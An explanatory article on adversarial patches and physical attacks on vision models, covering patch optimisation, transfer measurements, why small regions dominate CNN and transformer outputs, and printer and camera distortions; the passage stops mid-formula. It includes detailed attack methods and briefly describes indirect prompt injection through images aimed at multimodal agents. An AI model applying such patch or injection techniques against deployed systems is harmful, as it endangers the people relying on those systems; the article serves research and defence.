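# Adversarial patches and physical-world attacks on vision systems, from printed stickers to image-based prompt injection

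## What adversarial perturbations and patches are

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, often no bigger than a sticker, that makes a computer vision model misread images that contain it. An attacker computes the pattern with an optimisation program, prints it and puts it where a camera will capture it. Patches are one kind of *adversarial perturbation*, which is any change to an input computed to make a model give a wrong output, or an output the attacker chooses. A patch changes only one region of the image, and the pixels there can usually take any value. For example, a printed square can cause a detector to overlook the person holding it. Some other adversarial perturbations alter pixels slightly across a whole photograph, so they are not patches.

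A patch attack happens while the model is in use. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of patch attacks and defences, distinguishes it for this reason from data poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, and from backdoors, in which the attacker trains a hidden trigger into the model. A patch works even if nobody tampered with the model's training and the model performs well on ordinary pictures.

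### From pixels to scores

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network amounts to one long formula that turns pixel values into scores.

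An *image classifier* produces one score per category. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that sum to one, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the category with the highest probability becomes the label for the whole picture. *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) attacked face-recognition networks of this type, in which each category is a person. A system that uses such a network may also accept a match only if the highest probability exceeds a threshold.

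An *object detector* locates objects as well as naming them. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector's output as a list of predictions, each with a confidence that a given box contains an object and a set of probabilities over the possible classes. The detector reports an object only if these numbers clear certain thresholds. Attacking a detector is therefore a different problem from attacking a classifier, and the paper cites an earlier test in which physical adversarial examples that fooled classifiers failed against two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Detectors also tend to run on video from a moving camera, so fooling a few frames achieves little if the detector identifies the object correctly in the rest.

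A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It also computes scores, but over fragments of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every fragment that could come next, selects one and repeats. Its output is not limited to a fixed list of labels. Given a photograph of a junction, a classifier might output "stop sign" with a probability of 0.97, and a detector might output the same label with the coordinates of a box around the sign. Depending on the accompanying text, a VLM might describe the junction, answer a question about it or, where developers have connected the model to other software, output a command.

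### Perturbations, budgets and gradients

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posed the attack as an optimisation problem. Given a classifier f, an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a target label l, the attacker looks for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l and every value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The researchers called these altered images "adversarial examples". A person could hardly tell them from the originals, yet AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of them as ostriches.

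Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because the direction of the change at each pixel matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to a sample of handwritten digits, so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still got 51% of them right. When they used computed changes that were far fainter, it got none right.

A *norm budget* caps how large the change may be. The most common version limits the largest change to any single value, written ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, where η is the perturbation and ε the cap. With a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. Another version caps the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one value leaves less of the budget for the others.

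To find the right direction the attacker needs the *gradient*, a list with one entry for each pixel value that gives how fast the model's error would rise if that value went up slightly. Training uses the same calculation on the weights; the attacker holds the weights still and applies it to the image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step can be enough:

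η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the error that training tries to reduce, θ the weights, and y the correct label. Every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget, in whichever direction increases the error. On handwritten digits, with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, this one step gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%, though people could still read the digits.

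Goodfellow and colleagues also offered a reason why small changes can have large effects. In a weighted sum over n inputs, where the weights have an average size of m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight moves the sum by εmn. For example, a change of 0.004 in each of 150,000 pixel values, with an average weight of 0.01, moves the sum by 6, which can easily outweigh the lead of one label over another. The same limit on the change per pixel therefore allows a larger effect in a larger image. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. The argument shows that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough for adversarial examples to exist, but not that it accounts for all of them.

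A patch limits the area an attacker can change instead of how much each pixel can change. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) drew this contrast between its own printed images, in which every pixel could change but only slightly, and the patterned eyeglass frames printed by Sharif and colleagues that year, which changed only the pixels on the frames but by a large amount. Most attacks through a camera now limit the area. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 100 studies, explains that printing and photographing lose information, so a very small perturbation may not survive.

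### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, as with any openly published model. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has neither and may only be able to send photographs to a commercial face-recognition service and read the results. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* divides black-box methods into those that refine a patch through many queries and those that compute it on a substitute model, with the aim that it will also work on the target. The survey describes one query method, HardBeat, that produces patches from the predicted labels alone, without any probabilities.

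An attack *transfers* when it succeeds against a model that the attacker did not use to compute it. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) measured transfer across six classifiers, using digital images and no camera. A perturbation computed on the VGG-19 network changed the label of 77.8% of images on VGG-19 itself, 73.5% on its close relative VGG-16 and 53.6% on GoogLeNet, which has a different design. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with a perturbation computed on GoogLeNet changing 39.2% of labels on VGG-16. A report that an attack "transfers" is therefore incomplete unless it names both models.

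The same experiments introduced *universal* perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues had computed a new change for every image, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for one fixed change that alters the label of most images. On two of the six networks, they found one that worked on more than 90% of images not used to compute it. Even a perturbation computed from just 500 images, in a task with 1,000 categories, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones. A *universal patch* is the localised counterpart, a single pattern that works across many images or scenes. The standard example is the sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), designed to make a classifier report a toaster whatever else is on the table.

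Attacks also differ in whether they aim for a specific error. A *targeted* attack aims for one chosen output, such as getting a model to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong output, such as labelling a cat as anything else. For faces, Sharif and colleagues call these impersonation and dodging, and dodging was more consistent in their tests. All three people who wore the printed frames dodged recognition in at least 80% of attempts. Impersonation depended heavily on the pairing of wearer and target, with one wearer passing as the target 88% of the time and another only 16%. Untargeted success rates can also make an attack seem more serious than it is. Kurakin and colleagues note that on a task with many similar categories, an untargeted error may only confuse one breed of sled dog with another.

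Attacks on detectors usually have different goals. A *hiding attack* makes the detector miss an object that is there, such as a stop sign with a patch on it. An *appearing attack* makes it report an object that is not there, as when it detects a poster on a wall as a stop sign. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* calls these vanishing and fabrication attacks, and adds a third type in which the box is correct but the label is wrong. Zhao and colleagues explain that hiding an object requires only the confidence in the box or the probability of the class to fall below its threshold. Making an object appear requires both to be high enough.

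If a model produces text, an attacker can also try to control what it does next. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for placing an instruction in material that a language model will process, so that the model follows it as if its user had given it. The material may be a web page, an email or an image. The attack is possible because applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions.

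### The stages of a physical attack

A *physical attack* reaches the model only through a camera. According to *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a digital attacker edits pixels after the camera has captured them, while a physical attacker alters the object beforehand or interferes with the imaging itself, for example with a transparent film over the lens. Wang and colleagues express the model's input under a physical attack as x′ = x + R(M(δ), c), where δ is the computed pattern, M the manufacturing, R the camera's re-sampling of the manufactured object and c the conditions at the time. A deployed system continues past the model's input, so a full account of a patch attack has seven stages.

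1. Compute. The attacker optimises the pattern against one or more models. If the deployed model is a different one, everything afterwards depends on transfer.
2. Print. The pattern becomes ink on paper or cloth. Printers lose fine detail and shift colours, and Wang and colleagues expect even the smoothness of the paper to matter.
3. Place. Someone fixes the print to a sign, a wall or a shirt, where it may crease, hang at a bad angle or end up behind a parked van.
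4. Photograph. Distance, viewing angle, light, weather, motion blur and the quality of the sensor all alter the pattern.
5. Process. Software crops, resizes or compresses the picture before it reaches the model.
6. Infer. The model computes its scores, and the thresholds decide what it reports.
7. Act. The surrounding system does something with the report, or does nothing. A car brakes, a gate opens, a software agent clicks a button. The system may also compare the report with another sensor, wait for more frames or ask a person.

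Any of these seven stages can make the attack fail, and the losses multiply. If nine out of ten attempts survived each stage, fewer than half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48) would survive all seven. In practice, survival rates differ widely between stages. Brown and colleagues, for instance, found that their printed sticker had some effect on a phone app they had not designed it for, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

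The *attack success rate* is the share of trials that reach the attacker's goal, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the stage at which success was measured. The 77.8% for VGG-19 and Sharif and colleagues' 80% were both measured at inference, but the first used digital files that were never printed, placed or photographed, while the second used real frames on real faces, so the two numbers are not directly comparable. The *digital-to-physical gap* is the drop in success rate between a digital file and the same pattern after printing and photographing. The rate can drop again between inference and action, and this second drop has to be measured separately. A detector may miss a sign in most frames while the car still stops, because the few correct frames were enough or because a stored map already contained the sign, so a correct stop does not prove that the detector withstood the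 patch.

### A short chronology

The field started with changes to digital images. Szegedy and colleagues made near-invisible changes in 2013, and Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a one-step method in 2014. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed adversarial images, and Sharif and colleagues made adversarial eyeglass frames. In 2017, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* presented 3D objects that stay adversarial from many viewpoints, and Brown and colleagues made an adversarial sticker. From 2019, according to Wei and colleagues, attacks spread to clothing, lasers and projected light, and to infrared and laser-ranging sensors as well as ordinary cameras. The newest work, from 2025 and 2026, aims patches and printed signs at multimodal agents, which act on what a model makes of images and text together. The literature is still small. The January 2026 revision of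 Wei and colleagues' survey sorts 68 papers by the task under attack; 37 concern self-driving, and one concerns an embodied agent, meaning a robot or similar machine that acts on its surroundings.

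## How a patch is optimised, and why a small region can decide the output

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient only once, at the original image, although the gradient of a deep network can change a good deal over the length of the step. A stronger attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)))

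xᵗ is the image after t steps, and α is the step size, which is smaller than the budget ε. The clip operation pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 1. Researchers call the method projected gradient descent (PGD), even though this version increases the error. For a targeted attack, y becomes the label the attacker wants, and the attacker subtracts the step to lower the error for that label.

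### From a faint change to a patch

Two changes turn this into a patch attack. The first is a mask, which limits where pixels change. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write the patched image as

x′ = (1 − μ) ⊙ x + μ ⊙ δ

where δ holds the patch's pixel values and μ is an array of the same size as the image, with ones where the patch goes and zeros everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the arrays entry by entry. Outside the patch the original pixel survives, and inside it the patch value replaces the original completely. The formula contains only sums and products, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the error with respect to δ and update the patch alone.

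The second change drops the cap ε, so a patch pixel can take any value that a pixel can have. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, note that this freedom is equivalent to a very generous budget, ‖p − 0.5‖∞ ≤ 0.5, under which each value of the patch p may lie up to half the brightness scale away from mid-grey. The update therefore has the same form as before:

pᵗ⁺¹ = clip(pᵗ + α · sign(∇ₚJ(θ, x′, y)))

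Clipping only keeps the patch's pixel values between 0 and 1. The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so an attacker can compute it without knowing what the sticker will cover, whereas a faint perturbation has to be added to a particular picture.

### The patch operator and its averages

A patch computed for one photograph and one position may fail as soon as either changes. Brown and colleagues dealt with this by defining a patch operator A(p, x, l, t), which takes a patch p, applies a transformation t such as a rotation or a change of size, and pastes the result onto image x at location l. They then looked for the patch that does best on average:

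p̂ = arg maxₚ E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Pr(ŷ | …) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label ŷ when it receives the patched image. E is an average over random draws of the image, the transformation and the location, and arg max selects the patch with the highest average.

Averaging over images X prevents the patch from relying on a particular background, which makes it universal. Averaging over transformations T accounts for a sticker that is tilted or further away. This is a variant of expectation over transformation (EOT), the general method of optimising over random changes of view. Averaging over locations L means that the sticker does not have to be in a particular part of the frame. The logarithm gives most weight to draws in which the patch fails. A draw in which the target label has a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 to the average,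 while one with a probability of 0.01 contributes −4.6, so improving a failed draw can raise the average far more than improving a successful one.

The attacker can't compute these averages exactly, so they estimate them from samples. In Pintor and colleagues' procedure, the program starts from a random patch, draws a random transformation, pastes the patch onto a set of training images, runs the classifier and adds up the gradients. It then updates the patch and repeats the cycle many times. Pintor and colleagues also sum the error over several classifiers, hoping that a patch that works on all of them will transfer to others.

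LaVAN, a patch attack from 2018, changes the objective by replacing the log probability with the target label's score minus the score of the label the model gave the clean picture, so each step raises the first score and lowers the second. Brown and colleagues also disguised patches by restoring a limit on how far the patch could change from a chosen starting picture. A patch that resembled a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effect.

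### An illustrative budget

An attacker who confines the change to one region leaves most of the image unaltered. The simple calculation below, which is illustrative and doesn't describe a real network, shows why this restriction weakens the attack less than one might expect.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Suppose a linear scorer, the kind of weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, has weights that are all the same size, some positive and some negative. An attacker can then move the score by at most the size of one weight times the total budget, which is the sum of all the changes to the values, ignoring their signs.

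- A change of 8/255 to every value gives 150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 4,720.
- A patch over 5% of the area contains about 7,530 values. If each moves by 0.5 from mid-grey, the total is about 3,760.

The patch covers a twentieth of the image but has 80% of the whole-image attack's budget. Assuming that pixels start at mid-grey simplifies the calculation only slightly. A bright pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 but can fall by 0.9, so if the required direction is unrelated to the pixel's brightness, the average available movement is still 0.5.

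Suppose the camera records each value with an error of 5/255. This error is 63% of the change per pixel in the first attack but only 4% in the second, so it is close in size to the changes made by a faint pattern and much smaller than those made by a patch.

This comparison overstates the harm from purely random noise, because random errors mostly cancel in a sum. Independent errors of 5/255 in all 150,528 values would typically shift the total by only about 8. Errors that depend on the pattern, such as blur, weaken a faint pattern much more. Blur averages neighbouring pixels that the attacker has pushed in opposite directions.

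Real networks also differ from the linear scorer in how they respond to changes. The effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, some parts of the picture matter more than others, and a gradient computed at the start of a large change may poorly predict the effect of the whole change. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, found that it also matters whether the changed pixels lie together or apart, which makes no difference to the linear scorer. They attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the picture, layer after layer), and let the attack change 0.5% of the pixels. When these pixels formed one square tile, ResNet-50 still labelled 24% of the images correctly. When the attack could choose pixels anywhere in the image, accuracy fell to 0.16%. Part of this difference comes from the wider choice of pixels, but it still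 suggests that confining the changes to one patch weakens the attack, and that attackers accept this because a sticker is easy to print and place.

### The toaster sticker

Brown and colleagues tested their objective on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The five were Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. The target label was "toaster", and the experiment compared four ways of getting it:

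- a patch computed on all five models together and tested on the same five;
- a patch computed and tested on a single model;
- a patch computed on four models and tested on the fifth, as a black-box test;
- an ordinary picture of a toaster, as a control.

For each patch size, the researchers digitally pasted the patch at random locations into 400 randomly chosen test images and counted how often the classifier answered "toaster". The computed patches were far more effective than a picture of a real toaster, so the classifiers were responding to something other than a good likeness of a toaster. But effective patches had to be fairly large. The paper contrasts them with an earlier attack that changed the label of most images in a set of 32 × 32 pictures by altering a single pixel, or 0.1% of the area. That attack had a much easier task because it accepted any wrong label and computed a new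 change for each image.

In the best-known result, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table with a banana and a notebook on it as a banana with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it labelled a second photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence. The patch still worked after being printed on an ordinary colour printer and photographed, but VGG16 was one of the models used to compute it, and a photograph and a demonstration video do not establish a success rate.

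The test closest to a real black-box attack used the printed sticker on Demitasse, a third-party phone app, and gave the weak result already described. Brown and colleagues suggested that this might be because they had not optimised the patch for printing. The app's unknown model could equally have been the reason, and the test does not show which it was. They nevertheless claim in their introduction that the attack needs no prior knowledge of the lighting, the camera angle or the type of classifier. The held-out test supports the claim about classifiers only for networks trained on the same data, and two of the five, VGG16 and VGG19, are closely related.

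### Later measurements of transfer

All five of those networks date from 2016 or earlier, so the experiment is dated. ImageNet-Patch gives a better idea of how well such a patch transfers to other models. Pintor and colleagues computed ten patches, each for a different target label, on three small networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet). Each patch measures 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, or about 5% of the area, as in the budget example. They digitally pasted every patch into 5,000 test images with random shifts and rotations, then ran the patched images through 127 models. The table gives the range within each group of three models that they examined in detail.

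| Models tested | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Target label ranked first | Target label in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to compute the patches | 41–49 | 25.6–61.0% | 50.4–86.5% |
| Unseen, ordinary training | 20–28 | 1.7–10.6% | 8.3–32.6% |
| Unseen, adversarial training | 13–16 | 0.3–0.5% | 1.7–2.6% |
| Unseen, extra image distortions in training | 14–38 | 2.0–9.3% | 10.4–24.1% |
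| Unseen, much more training data | 6–23 | 0.8–10.4% | 7.3–35.7% |

On the twelve unseen models, the patches rarely produced the attacker's target label, with a best result of 10.6%. They also caused other errors, and often raised the target label's rank without bringing it to the top. GoogLeNet, for example, ranked the target first in 9% of cases and in its top five in 33%.

Some of the lost accuracy has nothing to do with optimisation, because any 50 × 50 square can cover part of the object. Pintor and colleagues therefore repeated the test with random patches. A model's accuracy on clean images closely predicted its accuracy with random patches, but was a weaker predictor with optimised ones. The adversarially trained models, which had learned from images with small, capped perturbations, lost less accuracy than the ordinary models and almost never gave the target label. Their training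 still protected them less against patches than against the kind of perturbation they had trained on.

The unseen models may still be vulnerable despite the low transfer rates. The patches came from three old networks, and the benchmark is presented as a quick approximation that an attack computed on the model itself would improve on. The figures apply mainly to an attacker who reuses someone else's sticker. That attacker can expect to lower a classifier's accuracy but has little control over which label it outputs.

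### Salience

Brown and colleagues proposed an explanation for why a small region can decide the output, but did not test it. A training picture in ImageNet has one correct label even if it shows several objects, so a classifier has to learn which object is the most "salient". A patch could therefore determine the label by being more salient to the network than any real object. The weak effect of the toaster picture fits this idea. But "salient" here means little more than "has a large effect on the output", so the explanation can't be tested until someone specifies a mechanism inside the network.

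An object detector labels each object separately, so Brown and colleagues expected one to label a toaster patch as a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the scene.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a more general explanation, in which adversarial examples push an image outside the range of natural pictures. Most patches do this, but so does a square of random noise, so it cannot explain why a computed patch does more damage than a random one.

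### Receptive fields and oversized features

In a convolutional network, the last convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of *local features*, each a list of numbers that describes the picture around one position. The network averages these features over the grid and computes the class scores from the average. Because this last step is linear, scoring each position separately and then averaging the scores gives the same answer, and it shows what each position contributes.

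The *receptive field* of a local feature is the part of the input that can influence it. In ResNet-50 it measures 483 × 483 pixels, larger than a whole 224 × 224 image, so a small patch lies within the receptive field of most local features. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) tested ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with an adversarial patch covering 3% of the pixels. The patch raised the share of positions where the local feature gave the wrong label from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the network as a whole got 99.9% of the pictures wrong.

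Xiang and colleagues also tested ImageNette, an easier subset of ImageNet with ten categories. There the patch raised the share of wrong local labels from 15.3% to 56.4%. More than four in ten positions still had the right label, yet the network misclassified 99.1% of the pictures. This can happen because the network averages scores of any size, so positions with very large scores have more influence on the result. The researchers found extremely large scores for the wrong class in the attacked images.

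Suppose, as a made-up example, that a grid has 49 positions. At the 12 nearest the patch, the score for "toaster" exceeds the score for "banana" by 7 points, and at the other 37 "banana" leads by 2. Toaster's leads total 84 points and banana's total 74, so the label is "toaster" even though it leads at only about a quarter of the positions.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, compared the largest change that a patch made to any local feature with the average length of the features in the clean image. In ResNet-50, with patches computed by LaVAN, this ratio grew with depth, from 1.05 in an early part of the network to 1.80, 2.98 and finally 3.39 at the last convolutional layer. They also derived an approximate minimum ratio for a successful attack, about 2.2 for this network and a patch covering 5% of the image, and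 99.2% of the tested images exceeded it. The derivation rests on several idealised assumptions, so this result supports it but does not prove it.

Their measurements also show that a pixel near the edge of a receptive field has very little influence on the feature, which corrects the simpler receptive-field account. Influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve, and the width of the region that matters grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. In practice the damage stays concentrated around the patch, and Xiang and colleagues make the same reservation in a footnote. The large receptive field gives the patch some reach, but its effect seems to come mostly from the large feature values near it, combined with plain averaging.

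There is also experimental evidence that large features help a patch succeed and are not just a side effect. When Yu and colleagues capped the length of local feature vectors inside the network, accuracy under attack improved, even when the attacker had full access to the modified model.

### Attention in vision transformers

Many newer vision models are *vision transformers* (ViTs), which combine information in a different way. A ViT cuts the picture into square tiles, often 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 image gives 196 tiles. It turns each tile into a list of numbers called a *token*. In every layer, the model computes three further lists from each token, known as its query, key and value, and mixes the tokens by *attention*:

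Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Softmax turns the scores for one query into weights, and the new content of that query's token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. An additional *class token* gathers information in the same way, and the model computes the label from it. A tile in one corner can therefore affect every other token within a single layer.

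In trained transformers, the queries tend to lie close together and the keys lie close together somewhere else. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that a patch can exploit this by shifting its own tile's key towards the queries, which can make that key the best match for nearly all of them. In their simplified model, a smaller shift is enough when the learned weights are large, the lists are long and the inputs are not centred on zero. Trained models appear to meet these conditions. For example, the largest singular value of the product of the query and key weights was about 61 in the first layer of ViT-B, against 0.8 before training.

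They turned the argument into an objective. With B = QKᵀ / √d and i* as the position of the patch's token, the attacker maximises

L = (1/n) Σⱼ Bⱼᵢ*

which is the average match between the patch's key and all n queries. The full attack combines this quantity across layers and adds it to the ordinary classification error. It uses the match scores before softmax for a reason. In a typical layer, the gradient that passes through the attention weights was about 20 times smaller than the gradient that passes through the values, so an ordinary attack treats the weights almost as constants.

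The tests used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a patch that filled exactly one tile in the top left corner, or 0.5% of the image. ViT-B labelled 85.0% of the clean pictures correctly. An ordinary iterated attack cut this to 13.5%, and adding a version of the attention term aimed at the class token cut it to 2.6%. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 49.0% under the strongest attack tested on it.

These results show that one tile can decide the output, but the reason is less clear. Lovisotto and colleagues added momentum to the ordinary attack, so that each step kept part of the direction of earlier steps. This reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 3.1% without any attention term, and adding the term reduced it to 0.1%. On another transformer, DeiT-B, the version of the term that covers all queries made the attack with momentum slightly weaker. Either ordinary attacks leave the attention weights mostly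 alone and corrupted values are enough to fool ViT-B in nearly every case, or ordinary attacks shift attention more than the gradient analysis suggests.

The evidence for the attention account is stronger in DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised some patches using the attention term alone, so the objective did not include the detector's output. On one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image reduced mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, from 54.4 to about 2, while an ordinary attack on the output reduced it to 31.8. The attention-only patch did more damage than the ordinary one in nine of the twelve model and patch-size combinations.

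The DETR patches are also relevant to Brown and colleagues' prediction about detectors. The evaluation excluded any detection box that lay mostly under the patch, so the objects counted as lost were elsewhere in the picture. A patch in the corner can therefore affect a whole scene even when the model labels each object separately. The DETR patches don't test the prediction directly, because they were designed to suppress objects, unlike a toaster patch.

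Fu and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a related attack, which chooses the tile that already receives the most attention. Attacking one tile reduced accuracy to 6.25% for DeiT-S, a transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, and to 24.00% for ResNet-50 itself. With a random tile, the accuracies were 7.41% and 31.57%, so the choice of tile mattered little for the transformer. This would be expected if every tile can directly influence every other. Their attention term added only about three points to the attack on DeiT-B, so here too the ordinary objective accounted for most of the drop in accuracy.

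Their experiments also help explain why several earlier studies had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. With the change to each pixel in the tile capped at 8/255, DeiT-S kept an accuracy of 66.8% and ResNet-50 only 51.2%. Without the cap, the order reversed. The earlier studies had mostly used small, capped changes, so their results are weak evidence about patches. The reversed ranking is less certain for larger models, though. With the same ordinary objective, DeiT-B scored 22.1% and ResNet-152 22.6%, practically a tie.

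Both sets of experiments were white-box and digital, and the attack computed a new patch for each picture. They show that a transformer is not inherently protected against a change to one tile. A universal sticker would need to be considerably larger, because it has to work through a camera and on pictures the attacker has never seen.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Recent work shows that patches still affect transformers, though it covers a narrow range of models. *Vision Transformers: The Threat of Realistic Adversarial Patches* (2025) adapted a method designed for convolutional networks and applied it to four ViT classifiers. It reports attack success rates, measured at the classifier's output, of 66.4% on a model trained on the standard ImageNet set and 40.0% on one trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. More training data also went with lower attack success in the ImageNet-Patch results,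 but it did not remove the weakness in either case.

Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, tested four older patch attacks, including the one by Brown and colleagues, on ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. Like Lovisotto and colleagues, they describe the patch as drawing attention to a small, high-contrast area and corrupting the class token. Their defence finds tokens with unusual statistics and transforms enough of them to cover at least half of the patch, which restored accuracy to within 2 to 3% of its normal level. This recovery supports the view that the attack depends on a few abnormal tokens. DINOv2 is also relevant to the salience explanation because Meta trained it without labels. Single-label training therefore cannot have shaped its internal features, although a classifier built on top of them still learns from labelled pictures.

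Transformers can produce abnormal tokens without any attack. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces unusually large tokens, which disturb the attention pattern on ordinary images, to a small set of neurons. Activating these neurons at chosen positions moved the large tokens there. Placing the tokens over misleading written words masked the local content, which improved the model's robustness to such typographic attacks by 43%. The experiment did not involve computed patches, so it only hints at a link with the oversized features in convolutional networks.

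Attackers have also begun to use the attention objective on models that produce text. *CaptionFool* (2026) selects the tiles that receive the most attention across a batch of pictures, then computes one universal pattern for them. Its objective combines an attention term, summed over the first six layers, with the captioning model's error. The method still uses a mask, a gradient and an average over images, as the toaster sticker did, but it replaces the classification error with an error over words.

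## What printers and cameras do to a patch

An optimiser treats a patch as an array of numbers, and most of the results so far come from pasting those numbers straight into an image file. A real sticker has to be printed and then photographed before it reaches the vision system. Suppose one pixel of the patch is a pure, bright green, with red, green and blue values of 0, 255 and 0.

### From the file to the model

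A screen emits light, while inks absorb some of the light that falls on the paper. A printer can therefore reproduce only a limited range of colours, called its *gamut*. Pure green usually lies outside it, so the printer's software substitutes a duller colour. Glossy paper can also reflect a lamp as a white spot. An attacker can measure much of this distortion by printing a chart of known colours. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The median difference between the requested and the printed colour was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid. Such measurements apply only to the combination of printer and paper used.

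The lens then spreads the light from each printed dot, and each sensor pixel averages the light that falls on it. If the green pixel has red neighbours, the camera may record a dull yellow. Distance makes this worse. The decals that Shrestha and colleagues designed were 2 metres wide and 256 pixels across, but each pixel of the simulated drone camera covered about 5.6 centimetres, so roughly 51 patch pixels merged into one. An attacker can imitate the blurring with a filter and use coarser shapes. The sensor also adds random noise, especially in dim light. An attacker can't predict the individual errors but can add similar noise during optimisation, as in EOT.

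Next, the *image signal processor* (ISP) turns the raw sensor readings into a photograph. Most sensors have a coloured filter over each pixel, so each pixel records only red, green or blue. The ISP estimates the two missing values from neighbouring pixels (demosaicing) and rescales the three colours so that white paper looks white under the current light (white balance). It also smooths noise, adjusts the contrast of dark and bright areas (the tone curve) and exaggerates edges (sharpening). Some of these adjustments depend on the whole scene, so the same green can come out differently when someone switches on a lamp.

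The image signal processor (ISP) is the hardest step to model. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) describes hardware ISPs as made of proprietary modules that are not differentiable and whose behaviour is unknown to the user, so an attacker can't compute gradients through them. The paper also describes earlier work that trained neural networks to imitate an ISP, and an attacker can compute gradients through those networks.

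Finally, software usually compresses and resizes the picture. JPEG compression splits it into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, which mostly removes fine detail. Resizing averages or skips pixels. Both procedures are public, so an attacker who knows the settings can reproduce them, but must approximate the rounding because it has no useful gradient.

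### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues measured the combined effect of these steps on faint changes to whole images. They attacked Inception v3 with three methods: the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, its iterated version (essentially PGD), and another iterative attack that aimed for the label to which the network gave the lowest probability. The last was meant to cause gross errors, such as calling a dog an aeroplane. None of the methods accounted for the printer or camera.

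The researchers printed clean and adversarial pictures on an office printer at 600 dots per inch and photographed the pages with a Nexus 5X phone. They took the photos in normal indoor light with the phone roughly facing the page, but deliberately left the exact angle, distance and lighting uncontrolled. Software then located QR codes in the corners of each page, corrected the perspective and cropped the photos to the individual pictures.

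They defined the *destruction rate* as the share of successful digital attacks that a transformation T undoes:

d = Σₖ C(Xᵏ, yᵏ) · [1 − C(Xᵏadv, yᵏ)] · C(T(Xᵏadv), yᵏ) / Σₖ C(Xᵏ, yᵏ) · [1 − C(Xᵏadv, yᵏ)]

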